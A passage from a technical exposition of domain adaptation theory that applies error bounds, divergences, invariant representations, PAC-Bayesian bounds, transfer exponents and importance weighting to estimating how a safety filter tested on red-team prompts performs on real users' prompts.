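Ben-David and colleagues argue that their result does not depend on S and T having no overlap. The two would overlap if each gave a very small probability to the points it lacks, and the result would be the same. For any given sample size, that probability can be so low that the sample almost certainly contains none of the added points.

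A better objection is that neighbouring points have opposite labels in the harmful case, whereas prompts with nearly the same wording usually deserve the same verdict. One could assume, for example, that all inputs within some distance of each other have the same label. If that distance exceeds the spacing of the points, the harmless examples from S determine the labels in T and the construction fails. For prompts, this assumption is plausible but has exceptions. Asking how to kill a child process is routine in programming, but deleting the word "process" changes the verdict. The assumption also helps only with users' prompts that are close to something the red team wrote.

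### Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough

In the second construction, λ is small and the divergence is large. The filters are the same, and S covers the whole line from 0 to 1. Its points are harmful up to 0.97, harmless from 0.97 to 0.99, and harmful again from 0.99 to 1. T lies entirely between 0.99 and 1, on points that alternate with those of S. Again, the points in T are either all harmful or all harmless.

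If everything in T is harmful, the filter that flags everything is right about all of T and wrong about 2% of S, so λ is 0.02. If everything in T is harmless, the filter with its cut-off at 0.97 is right about all of T and wrong about 1% of S, so λ is 0.01. In each case H contains a filter that does well on both distributions, but it is a different filter, and the data are again identical. Any filter's error on T in the harmful case and its error on T in the harmless case still add up to 1. The algorithm cannot simply pick the filter with the lowest source error, because that is the one with its cut-off at 0.97, which is wrong about all of T when T is harmful.

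Half the divergence is 0.99, because the last hundredth of the line contains 1% of S and all of T. In safety testing, this corresponds to a large group of users whose prompts fall in a region the red team barely sampled. A rule that works for both the red team's prompts and these users' prompts may well exist, but it can't be identified from the red team's labels.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift is unnecessary when the divergence and λ are small, and cannot replace either condition otherwise. This is awkward for the many methods that assume it. Keeping the content policy fixed between the test and the release is therefore not enough for a developer's test result to carry over to deployment.

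### How many unlabelled user prompts would help

Unlabelled user prompts can be essential even when S covers T well. Redko and colleagues present a theorem whose construction has three inputs, which we can restate as three kinds of prompt. Suppose that very short and very long prompts are harmful, medium ones are harmless, and each kind makes up a third of S. A filter can flag only the prompts on one side of a length limit, so unless it also flags medium prompts, it can catch the short ones or the long ones but not both. Half of T is medium, and the other half is either all short or all long, which unlabelled prompts from T would reveal.

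In each case, some filter makes no errors on T, and no kind of prompt is more than 1.5 times as likely under T as under S. But a developer who has only red-team prompts cannot tell which filter to choose, and the wrong one misclassifies half of T. The developer could identify the right filter from a handful of unlabelled user prompts, but not from more red-team labels.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied covariate shift under very strong assumptions about how S and T are related, including that some classifier in a small class makes no errors on T. Even then, the total number of examples the algorithm needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which samples of nearly the minimum size are enough. Most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from T, and the labelled source sample can be no larger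 than in ordinary learning. This helps developers because collecting user prompts is much cheaper than labelling them.

The growth arises because covariate shift is informative only about inputs that appear in both samples. If N prompts are equally likely under both distributions, samples of m prompts from S and n from T have about mn/N matches. A thousand-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences. If these were equally likely, a million prompts from each distribution would give 10⁻¹⁸ expected matches, and one expected match would take 10¹⁵ prompts from each. Real prompts are far from equally likely, so common ones do recur, but rare ones would still go unmatched.

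These are worst-case results, and a developer may have good reason to think the worst case is unlikely. Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead start with a probability distribution over the possible correct labellings and update it on the two samples. They prove that the remaining uncertainty about the target labels, measured as entropy, sets a lower limit on the error of any algorithm. In the construction with alternating points, a developer who gives the harmful case a probability of 10% cannot get the expected target error below 10%, however many prompts the samples contain.

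### Making S and T look alike

A developer can try to reduce a large divergence by changing how the filter represents prompts. A neural network converts each prompt into a list of numbers, its representation, and classifies the prompt from that list. In a domain-adversarial neural network, a second network serves as the domain classifier, and training adjusts the first network so that the second cannot distinguish representations of prompts from S and T. If training succeeds completely, the representations have the same distribution under S and T, so their divergence is zero. Researchers call such a representation invariant.

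Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that learning such a representation can turn a problem with a perfect solution into one with none. In their counterexample, S is uniform between −1 and 0, with its upper half harmful, and T is uniform between 1 and 2, with its lower half harmful. A filter that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either, so λ is 0 for the class of filters that flag an interval.

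The representation then adds 1 to every point in S and subtracts 1 from every point in T. Both distributions are now uniform between 0 and 1, and the divergence is zero. But the upper half is harmful in S and the lower half is harmful in T, so any filter that is right about a point in S is wrong about the same point in T. The source and target errors of any filter therefore add up to 1, so λ is 1, and a filter with no errors on S is wrong about all of T.

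For interval filters, the bound was vacuous both before and after the change. Before the change, λ was 0 and half the divergence was 1, so the developer could tell from unlabelled data that the bound was vacuous. Afterwards, the source error and the estimated divergence were both zero, so the developer could not detect the problem without target labels.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes failures of this kind to lost information. In the counterexample, −0.3 is harmful and 1.7 is harmless, but the representation maps both to 0.7, so no later step can separate them. The paper criticises the standard bounds for treating the representation as fixed, and its own bound includes a penalty for transformations that cannot be reversed.

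Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to recognise handwritten and photographed digits, using three public datasets whose digit frequencies differ. In all four pairings of source and target, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They observed the same pattern with stronger networks on artificially unbalanced data. This fits the theory, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar decline. In either case, a developer who watched only the source accuracy would have kept training after target accuracy peaked.

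### Harmful requests are common in S and rare in T

Invariant representations have a further problem when S and T contain different shares of harmful prompts, as they do in red-teaming. A filter that works from an invariant representation flags the same share of prompts in S and T. Call that share q. In the running example, 75% of S is harmful, so the source error is at least the difference between q and 0.75. Only 3% of T is harmful, so the target error is at least the difference between q and 0.03. Whatever q is, the two errors add up to at least

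0.75 − 0.03 = 0.72.

So λ is at least 0.72, even if H contained a perfect filter before the alignment. If training brings the source error down to 5%, the filter must flag at least 70% of S, and therefore of T. Since only 3% of T is harmful, at least 67% of all user prompts would be ordinary requests that the filter blocks.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit that also covers partial alignment:

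source error + target error ≥ ½ · (label distance − representation distance)².

The label distance compares the shares of harmful prompts, and the representation distance compares the representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The formula applies when the label distance is at least as large as the representation distance. For shares of 75% and 3%, the label distance is 0.68, so full alignment (a representation distance of 0) gives a limit of 0.23. This is weaker than the 0.72 from simple counting, and the paper acknowledges that its limit is not always the tightest. The limit holds even if the network transforms red-team prompts and user prompts in different ways.

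A less demanding kind of alignment avoids this conflict. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) no longer requires the two distributions of representations to match, and proves that the relaxed version leads to a low target error under explicit assumptions about the data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proposes measuring how much of the region covered by T lies within the region covered by S. In the running example, ordinary user requests would only have to resemble the red team's ordinary requests, and it would not matter that ordinary requests make up 97% of T and 25% of S. But ordinary user requests could also end up resembling harmful ones, and unlabelled data would not reveal this.

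### When the prompt does not determine the label

This section has so far assumed covariate shift, which fails when the correct label depends on something the prompt leaves out. In the earlier example, suppose that questions about the lethal dose of a medicine make up 5% of both S and T and have the same wording in each. On the red team, 90% of the people who ask intend harm, compared with 5% of the users who ask. The other users who ask are nurses, students and worried parents. Suppose also that every other prompt is as common in S as in T and that the filter handles all of these prompts correctly.

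The divergence is zero for any class of filters that read only the text. Such a filter must treat all the dose questions alike. If it flags them, its error is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 on S and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on T. If it lets them through, its error is 0.045 on S and 0.0025 on T. The errors sum to 0.0525 for flagging and 0.0475 for letting through, so λ is the smaller sum, 0.0475. Training on red-team labels produces the filter that flags the questions, and its error is 9.5 times as high in deployment as in the test.

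For such cases, Zhao and colleagues replace λ in the bound with the average difference between the correct labels in S and T. Their divergence is similar to the HΔH-divergence and is also zero here. The probability that a dose question is harmful differs by 0.85 between S and T, and these questions make up 5% of the prompts, so the average difference is 0.0425. The bound is 0.005 + 0 + 0.0425 = 0.0475, which equals the target error, while the bound with λ is slightly higher at 0.0525. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, instead compares the trained filter with the best filter for T, which counts the label difference twice. The best filter for T has an error of 0.0025, so this bound is 0.0025 + 0.085 = 0.0875, plus an allowance for finite samples.

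The developer still needs target labels with all of these versions, because the label difference is as unobservable as λ without them. The labels also have to come from people who know the context. A reviewer who sees only the text of a dose question will probably guess, and if reviewers guess the same way for S and T, their labels will show no difference even if one exists.

The developer could instead give the filter more information, such as the earlier conversation or the type of account. If the label depends only on what the filter now receives, covariate shift holds again. However, S and T are then further apart, because a red team will have few conversations from hospital accounts. The difference between testing and use now appears in the divergence, which the developer can at least estimate from unlabelled data. The filter will still lack some context, since a user can falsely claim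 to be a nurse.

### What a small labelled sample from deployment buys

Suppose the developer labels a few hundred user prompts after a limited release and trains a filter on the weighted error, with weight α on the target error. The 2009 theorem of Ben-David and colleagues compares the resulting filter with the best filter for T in H. Without constants and logarithms, which they also drop when looking for the best α, its target error exceeds that of the best filter by at most

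2 · √v · √(α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) + 2 · (1 − α) · A.

Here v is the VC dimension, m_T is the number of labelled user prompts, m_S is the number of labelled red-team prompts, and A is the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling allowance, and λ.

For a simple class with v = 10, a set of 10,000 labelled red-team prompts and A = 0.10, the divergence and its allowance contribute 0.03 to A, and λ contributes 0.07. The values in the table are useful for comparing options, but they are not valid limits because they omit the constants.

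| Labelled user prompts | Best α | Excess error, best α | Excess error, user prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.263 | none available |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.252 | 0.447 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.283 |
| 800 | 0.52 | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

With 200 user prompts, training on them alone would be much worse than adding the red-team prompts. At the best α, each user prompt counts about five times as much as a red-team prompt. With 800 user prompts, the red-team prompts hardly improve the result, and at v/A² = 1,000 user prompts they can be ignored. Red-team prompts alone never bring the value below 2A = 0.20, however many there are. If S and T were known to be equivalent, A would be 0 and every prompt would get the same weight.

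The calculation requires λ, which the developer doesn't know. Suppose the developer has 800 user prompts and sets λ to zero, so that A is 0.03. The formula then gives α = 0.14 instead of 0.52, and a limit of 0.114 on the excess error. With the true A, the limit at that α is 0.234. Leaving out λ therefore makes the choice of α slightly worse and the stated limit about half as large as it should be. A safer way to choose α is to train filters with several values of α and compare them on user prompts kept out of training.

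The developer could instead keep the 800 labelled prompts for testing. In the running example, the filter that flags only direct requests would make about 16 mistakes on them. The exact 95% upper limit on its target error would be about 0.03, whereas the general bound was 0.81.

A sample of this size provides much less information about harmful requests. Only about 24 of the 800 prompts would be harmful, and the filter would miss about 16 of them. The 95% interval for its miss rate on harmful requests is roughly 45% to 84%. The red team's 10,000 prompts include 7,500 harmful ones, but 93% of those are direct requests, which this filter always catches.

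## Narrower divergences and how tight they are in practice

### Two weaknesses of the HΔH-divergence

In the running example, half the HΔH-divergence contributes 0.72 to a bound of 0.77. This term is the largest change, between testing and deployment, in how often any two filters in H disagree. Two pairs of filters reach 0.72, and neither includes the filter the developer wants to deploy, which flags only direct requests.

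The divergence is also symmetric, so swapping S and T leaves it unchanged, even though a test that covers everything users do is more informative than one that covers half of it. In another invented example, every prompt has a danger score, each filter in H flags all prompts above some cut-off, and the right cut-off is 1. The red team's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the users' scores from 0 to 1. Filters with cut-offs at 0 and 1 disagree on half of S and all of T, so half the divergence is 0.5. For a filter with a source error of 1%, the bound is therefore 51%, but the filter's true target error is at most 2%, because no score is more than twice as likely among users as on the red team.

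Now let the red team's scores range from 0 to 1 and the users' from 0 to 2. Half the divergence is still 0.5. A filter with its cut-off at 2 makes no mistakes on S, where every prompt is harmless, but it misses all the harmful prompts in T, which are half of what users send. Its error rises from 0 to 0.5, so the bound of 0.5 is exact in this direction.

### Mistakes of different sizes

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to losses that grade mistakes by size. Their discrepancy distance is

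max |average loss between h and h′ under S − average loss between h and h′ under T|,

where the maximum again runs over all pairs in H. If the loss is 1 when two filters disagree and 0 when they agree, this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. With other losses it can be much smaller. Suppose the filters rate severity from 0 to 1, and the loss is the difference between two ratings. If the filters may give any rating to any prompt, the discrepancy in the running example is 0.72, as before. If every filter in H rates ordinary requests between 0 and 0.1 and direct requests between 0.9 and 1, the discrepancy falls to 0.10, even with no restriction on disguised requests. The filters can still disagree about ordinary requests, but only slightly.

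Mansour and colleagues also proved a different bound. Let s be the best filter in H for S, and t the best for T. Then

target error of h ≤ target error of t + S(h ≠ s) + S(s ≠ t) + discrepancy.

In the class of three filters that search for forbidden phrases, the filter that flags direct requests is best for both S and T. The new bound for that filter is 0.02 + 0 + 0 + 0.69 = 0.71, compared with 0.81 from the basic bound. The basic bound counts the errors of good filters in the source error and again in λ. The new bound isn't always lower, because s and t may disagree on many red-team prompts even when some third filter does fairly well on both distributions. Computing it also requires target labels, since t and its error are unknown without them.

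For finite samples, Mansour and colleagues replace the VC dimension with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the prompts collected. This usually gives a smaller allowance, because the VC dimension must cover the worst possible set of prompts. They also propose reweighting the source examples to minimise the discrepancy. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, replaced the fixed weights with a more flexible scheme and obtained more favourable bounds. But the discrepancy is still symmetric and measured on the worst pair of hypotheses.

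### Comparing other filters only with the deployed one

The derivation of the basic bound uses the divergence only once, to limit how far the disagreement between h and the best joint hypothesis j can rise from S to T. The developer doesn't know j but does know h. So the maximum can run over the possible partners of h instead of over all pairs, and it can ignore partners whose disagreement with h falls:

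rise = max [T(h ≠ h′) − S(h ≠ h′)], over all h′ in H,

target error ≤ source error + rise + λ.

Of the four filters in the class, the one that flags everything has the largest rise in disagreement with the direct-request filter. The two disagree on 30% of S and 99% of T, so the rise is 0.69 and the bound is 0.74, only slightly better than 0.77.

If the developer can rule out the filter that flags everything, the bound becomes 0.05, while the basic bound for the remaining three filters is still 0.77. The direct-request filter disagrees with "flag nothing" on 70% of S and 1% of T, and with "flag direct and disguised requests" on 5% of S and 2% of T. Both disagreements are lower on T than on S, so the largest rise is zero, which comes from comparing h with itself. The largest rise also depends on direction, and would be 0.69 if the users' prompts were the source and the red team's the target.

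As with the two-filter class, the low bound rests on the unchecked assumption that λ is zero.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, developed this idea for classifiers with many labels. Their margin disparity discrepancy measures disagreement with a margin loss, which also penalises a classifier when its top label scores only slightly higher than the next. This loss is smooth enough to train a neural network on, and they used it in an algorithm with state-of-the-art accuracy at the time. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* points out that the margin penalty loosens the bound. It also fixes the trained classifier, but counts plain disagreements instead of using a margin loss.

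### Why a very flexible class gives the maximum

Large neural networks can bring half the HΔH-divergence close to 1 by detecting differences in wording between red-teamers and users. One such network paired with the filter that flags nothing is enough to produce this value, even if nobody would deploy either.

Even with h fixed, the bound is still vacuous for every filter, including a perfect one, if the class can separate S from T and combine that with the decisions of h. Such a class contains an h′ that copies h on every prompt that looks like the red team's and reverses h on every prompt that looks like a user's. The disagreement between h and h′ then rises from 0 on S to 1 on T.

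The sampling allowance also grows with flexibility. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) cites a result that the VC dimension of common networks with p parameters in l layers can grow in proportion to p · l · log(p/l). For a million parameters in ten layers, this is on the order of 10⁸, so the VC allowance is uninformative unless there are far more prompts than that.

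A useful bound on a neural network therefore has to exclude some of the functions the network could compute. The methods below differ mainly in how they exclude them.

### The disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from an identity. If f is the correct labelling, then

target error = source error + [T(h ≠ f) − S(h ≠ f)].

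The part in brackets is the disagreement discrepancy between h and f. Nobody can compute it without target labels, but anyone can compute the same quantity for h and another classifier. So they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on S and disagree with it on T as much as possible. They then assume that the discrepancy between h and the critic is at least as large as the one between h and f. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

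target error ≤ source error on the sample + discrepancy with the critic on the samples + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)],

where n_S is the number of labelled source examples and n_T the number of unlabelled target examples. The bound has no λ. It has no VC dimension either, because the critic is trained on one part of the data and measured on another. With 10,000 prompts from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is only 0.034.

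To keep the critic from reversing h on T, Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to linear functions of the network's features (its internal representation of an input) or of its logits (its score for each label). They illustrate the benefit with points on a plane, where a straight line separates S from T perfectly, so the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum. But no straight line can both agree with the trained classifier on S and disagree with it on all of T. The largest discrepancy is about 0.5, so the classifier must be right on about half of T or more.

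They defend the assumption by arguing that the correct labelling exists independently of h, whereas the critic is found by searching for a labelling under which h performs badly. If even that search finds no simple rule that fits S and implies many errors on T, it is more plausible that h has low target error than that the correct labelling is complicated. They add that a truly worst-case labelling would give h an accuracy of exactly 0% on T, which hardly ever happens.

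However, Rosenfeld and Garg note that this assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling term. Suppose 10% of user prompts are harmful requests in a code that the red team never used, and that no available critic flags them. The direct-request filter then has a target error of 0.12. If the only available critics are the filter itself and the one that also flags disguised requests, the largest discrepancy is zero. The bound would then wrongly limit the error to 0.05, and no one could detect the mistake from the unlabelled prompts.

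The argument is also weaker for safety filters than for most classifiers. It relies on the assumption that nobody chose the target inputs to defeat h, but some users write prompts to get past the filter.

### How the disagreement discrepancy performed on images

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical images. They compared it with methods that predict target error from a network's confidence. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and true target error, and how often the true error did not exceed the prediction. The columns for adversarial training cover networks trained to make S and T look alike.

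| Method | Average distance, other training | Prediction held, other training | Average distance, adversarial training | Prediction held, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 26% | 0.081 | 18% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits | 0.150 | 99% | 0.094 | 75% |
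| Disagreement discrepancy, logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 76% | 0.064 | 42% |

The confidence methods come closer on average, but they usually predict too low an error. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this underestimate grows as the true error grows. The bound from the logits held in 99% of cases with ordinary training, and it stayed below 1 even where accuracy had dropped by 70 percentage points. This is good evidence that the assumption is reasonable for natural shifts between image collections.

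With adversarial training, the logit bound held in only 75% of cases, a problem Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted. A critic with a large discrepancy can also serve as a domain classifier, and adversarial training removes the differences that a domain classifier uses. The search then finds no such critic, even when h is inaccurate on T. A similar problem arises when the critic has too few features. As Rosenfeld and Garg remove features, the bound gets lower and eventually stops being valid.

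An average distance of 15 percentage points is acceptable for a classifier that may be wrong on a third of its inputs, but it is far too coarse for a developer to tell whether a filter misses one harmful prompt in a hundred or one in a thousand. Better critics would not be enough, because the sampling term alone is 3.4 points with 10,000 prompts on each side. That term is at least 18 points for some of the image shifts, which had only 68 target examples.

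### Averaging over many filters

One can measure the average disagreement within a group of trained filters instead of searching for the worst partner of h. PAC-Bayesian theory does this with a randomised classifier, which draws a filter for each prompt from a probability distribution. Training determines which filters get high probability.

Draw two filters independently. Let d be the probability that they disagree on a prompt, and e the probability that both are wrong. With two labels, filters that disagree are never both wrong and never both right, so the average error of the randomised classifier is ½d + e. Only e depends on the correct labels. Germain, Habrard and colleagues based two bounds on this split, which Breitholtz and Johansson restate. Without the allowances for finite samples, the 2013 bound is

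target error ≤ source error + ½ |d under T − d under S| + |e under T − e under S|,

and the 2016 bound, which assumes covariate shift and that S covers everything in T, is

target error ≤ ½ · (d under T) + (largest density ratio) · (e under S).

Suppose the randomised classifier chooses with equal probability between a filter that flags only direct requests and one that also flags disguised requests. On a disguised request, two draws disagree half the time and are both wrong a quarter of the time. The disagreement d is therefore 0.025 under S and 0.01 under T, and the joint error e is 0.0125 under S and 0.005 under T. The source error is 0.025 and the target error is 0.01. The 2013 bound gives 0.025 + 0.0075 + 0.0075 = 0.04. The largest density ratio is 0.97/0.25 = 3.88, for ordinary requests, so the 2016 bound gives 0.005 + 3.88 × 0.0125 = 0.0535. Both bounds are within 0.05 of the true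 target error, and neither changes if H also contains the filters that flag nothing or everything.

The 2013 bound still includes the change in e, which can't be measured without target labels. If training gives nearly all the probability to one filter, d is close to zero under both distributions, and almost all of the shift's effect appears in that unknown term. The 2016 bound doesn't need target labels, but it multiplies every source error by the largest density ratio. In the example, it multiplies errors on disguised requests by 3.88, although these make up a smaller share of user requests than of red-team requests.

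These guarantees cover the randomised classifier, but a developer would normally deploy a single network. The difference in error may be small in practice. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* compared the average error of a randomised network with the error of the network at its centre in more than 4,000 experiments. The gaps on the source and target samples added up to 0.007 on average. Measuring the target gap requires target labels, so a developer without them would have to assume that it is small.

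### Bounds computed on digits and chest X-rays

With finite samples, a PAC-Bayesian bound must also include an allowance for how much the filters learned from the data. The developer fixes a probability distribution over filters (the prior) in advance, and the allowance grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this prior and the distribution after training. In one standard version, the allowance for m labelled examples is at least 2 · KL/m. If m is 10,000, a KL divergence of 5,000 makes the bound vacuous. If the bound also multiplies the allowance by a largest density ratio of 11, a KL divergence of about 450 is enough. Divergences this large are easy to reach because training moves a neural network's weights far from any prior chosen without data.

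Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 papers with domain adaptation bounds and found that none had calculated the value of its whole bound. In 22 of them, the bound contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels. They then computed four bounds for neural networks, including the two by Germain and colleagues. The third is based on importance weighting, which weights each source example by its density ratio. The fourth is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples that uses a similarity measure instead of a hypothesis class.

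The experiments used easy conditions. One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with source and target mixing plain digits and digits on coloured backgrounds in different proportions. The other was to recognise chest X-rays without findings. Its source contained all of one hospital collection and a fifth of another, and its target was the rest of the second collection. In both tasks, covariate shift held by design, the source covered the target, and the largest density ratio was about 11. The calculations used the exact density ratios and the target labels that the 2013 bound needs.

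All four bounds were still above 1 on both tasks until Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to choose the prior. They trained the network on that part for one epoch (one pass through the data), centred the prior on the resulting weights, continued training on all the data, and evaluated the bounds on the rest. This made the KL divergence much smaller, and some bounds fell below 1. The 2013 bound was the tightest, with importance weighting close behind. The 2016 bound was looser because it multiplies all errors by 11, and the maximum mean discrepancy bound was looser because the distance between the images was large and training could not reduce it.

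A bound below 1 isn't necessarily useful. In a task with two equally common labels, guessing gives an error of 0.5, so a bound above 0.5 doesn't show that the network learned anything that carries over to T. The bounds were also poor guides to when to stop training, since the lowest bound did not coincide with the lowest target error.

Getting a tight bound from red-team data would be harder than in either task. In the X-ray task, the source data already included a fifth of the second collection, with labels. The equivalent for a safety filter would be a test set that included a large sample of labelled user prompts, and a developer who had that sample would not need the bound.

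### Experiments on text

The studies on text mostly test whether a divergence can rank shifts by how much they increase error, which is easier than bounding the error. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* reports rank correlations between the estimated divergence and the actual difference between source and target error, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

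| Data | HΔH-divergence | Divergence with the trained classifier fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Relations between passages of text | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Images of digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Two other image collections | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All data | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Fixing the classifier helped on both kinds of text, and it made the ranking worse only on the two other image collections. For comparison, a statistic designed purely to detect shift had a correlation of 0.29 on all the data, and the divergence from the 2013 bound by Germain and colleagues had 0.27. (Their theory covers only two labels, whereas many of these tasks had more.)

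In *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022) studied discourse parsers, which classify how two passages are related, for instance whether one gives the cause of the other. In more than 2,400 experiments on news, biomedical articles, TED talks, Reddit posts and other genres, the divergence computed with the classifier fixed tracked the change in error better than general-purpose tests of whether two samples differ.

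*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* also used target labels to check how large λ is, by searching for a single classifier with a low combined error on the source and target samples. The search usually found one with an error near zero. Most of the values above about 0.3 came from text, which the paper attributes to greater uncertainty about the correct labels, so assuming a small λ seems riskier for text than for images. Even the low values are only weak evidence that λ is small, because the search measured errors on the samples it trained on, and a network that had memorised both samples would also score near zero.

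These experiments ran small classifiers on word counts or on features from BERT, a language model released in 2018. The results can help a developer choose between test sets for a safety filter, but they do not put an upper limit on a chatbot's failure rate.

### The transfer exponent

A test set can differ greatly from T and still be excellent for training, if it contains many examples of the cases that are hard to decide. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, capture this with an asymmetric measure. The excess error of a filter is its error minus the lowest error in H. A number r is a transfer exponent from S to T if, for some constant C and every filter in H,

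(target excess error)^r ≤ C · (source excess error).

With C = 1 and r = 1, a filter with a source excess error of 1% has a target excess error of at most 1%. With r = 2 the limit is 10%, and with r = 3 it is 22%. For any exponent r, target excess error goes to zero as source excess error does. By contrast, the basic bound never falls below λ plus half the divergence, even with unlimited source data.

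In the example with danger scores, where the red team covers 0 to 2 and users cover 0 to 1, r is 1 and C is 2. If the ranges are swapped, no exponent works, because a filter with no source error can miss half of T. The exponent can also be 1 when S and T have no prompts in common. If the red team writes in capitals, users write in lower case, and every filter in H ignores case, then C and r are both 1, even though density ratios between the two sets are undefined.

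The exponent depends largely on how often S contains borderline cases. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider filters with a cut-off and a target distribution that is uniform around the correct cut-off. If the density of source examples is proportional to their distance from that cut-off, r is 2. A slightly misplaced cut-off then causes few errors on S and many more on T. A red team that writes mainly blatant requests would produce such a distribution. If source examples instead concentrate around the cut-off, r can be less than 1, and each source example is more useful than a target example. Choosing difficult prompts can thus make a red-team set better for training a filter than a random sample of user prompts, even though it makes the source error a worse estimate of the target error.

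*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) translates the exponent into an effective sample size, in which n source examples count for about n^(1/r) target examples. With r = 2, 10,000 red-team prompts are worth about 100 user prompts. The VC dimension v changes the exchange rate somewhat. According to Hanneke and Kpotufe, when the labels contain almost no noise, no learning method can guarantee an excess target error much below the smaller of

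(v/n_S)^(1/r) and v/n_T,

apart from constant factors, where n_S and n_T now both count labelled examples. For v = 10, r = 2 and 10,000 red-team prompts, the first expression is 0.032, and about 316 labelled user prompts bring the second to the same value.

The formula implies that, in the worst case, combining the two sets gains little over using the better one alone. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) later showed that this holds only for some pairs of distributions. For others, the two sets carry complementary information, and a method that uses both can learn much faster.

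The 2020 analysis mostly assumes that the best filter for S is also a best filter for T. Without this assumption, the limit must also include the best source filter's excess error on T, which is as unobservable as λ. The exponent is unknown too, since it depends on errors on T. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that learns at nearly the best possible rate without knowing the exponent, by looking for the lowest target error among filters with a low source error. The developer gets a good filter but no number for its target error.

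## Reweighting red-team results to match deployment

A tester can estimate the target error itself by weighting each red-team result by the ratio of its prompt's probability among users (T) to its probability in the red-team tests (S). The method works for any fixed model, including a chatbot, and needs neither a hypothesis class nor λ. It assumes covariate shift, and the tester has to know the ratio for each prompt.

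### Turning an average over S into an average over T

The weight of a prompt x, also called its density ratio, is w(x) = T(x)/S(x). A prompt with a weight of 3 is three times as likely to come from users as from the red team. Since T(x) equals S(x) · w(x),

target error = Σ T(x) · g(x) = Σ S(x) · w(x) · g(x).

The last sum is an average over S, so a tester can estimate it by adding up the weights of the red-team prompts on which the model failed and dividing by the number of prompts tested. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) note in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples.

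Besides covariate shift, the equation holds only if S(x) is above zero for every prompt users might send. A prompt the red team could never write has no weight, and the sum leaves out any failures on it.

In the running example, the weight is 0.97/0.25 = 3.88 for ordinary requests, 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 for disguised ones and 0.01/0.70 = 0.014 for direct ones. Take a model that fails on 1% of direct requests, no ordinary requests and 20% of disguised requests. Its source error is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 1.7%. With the weights, the sum becomes

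0.70 × 0.014 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.0041,

which is the true target error of 0.41%. Almost all of it comes from disguised requests.

The result depends on how the tester divides the prompts. If the tester sorts them only into harmful and ordinary requests, every harmful request gets a weight of 0.03/0.75 = 0.04, and the estimate is 0.07%, one sixth of the correct value. Dividing the prompts into three kinds gives the right answer only if, within each kind, the model fails as often on the red team's prompts as on the users'.

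### Two bounds that need only the source error

Sometimes a tester knows the overall source error but not which prompts caused it, for instance because a developer has published only a total attack success rate. Replacing every weight with the largest one, M, gives a bound that holds wherever the failures are:

target error ≤ M · source error.

For the model above, the limit is 3.88 × 1.7% = 6.6%. No smaller limit would be valid for every model with the same source error, because a model that fails on 6.8% of ordinary requests and on no others also has a source error of 1.7%, and its target error is 6.6%.

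This bound multiplies the source error, whereas divergence-based bounds add a fixed amount to it. It is therefore much tighter for models that rarely fail on S. For the filter that flags only direct requests, it gives 0.19 instead of 0.77. After 520 prompts with no failures, the 0.57% limit on the source error becomes a 2.2% limit on the target error.

A second bound uses the typical size of the weights instead of the maximum. The gap between the two errors is the average of [w(x) − 1] · g(x) over S. Because the weights average 1 under S, subtracting the source error from g(x) doesn't change this average:

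target error − source error = Σ S(x) · [w(x) − 1] · [g(x) − source error].

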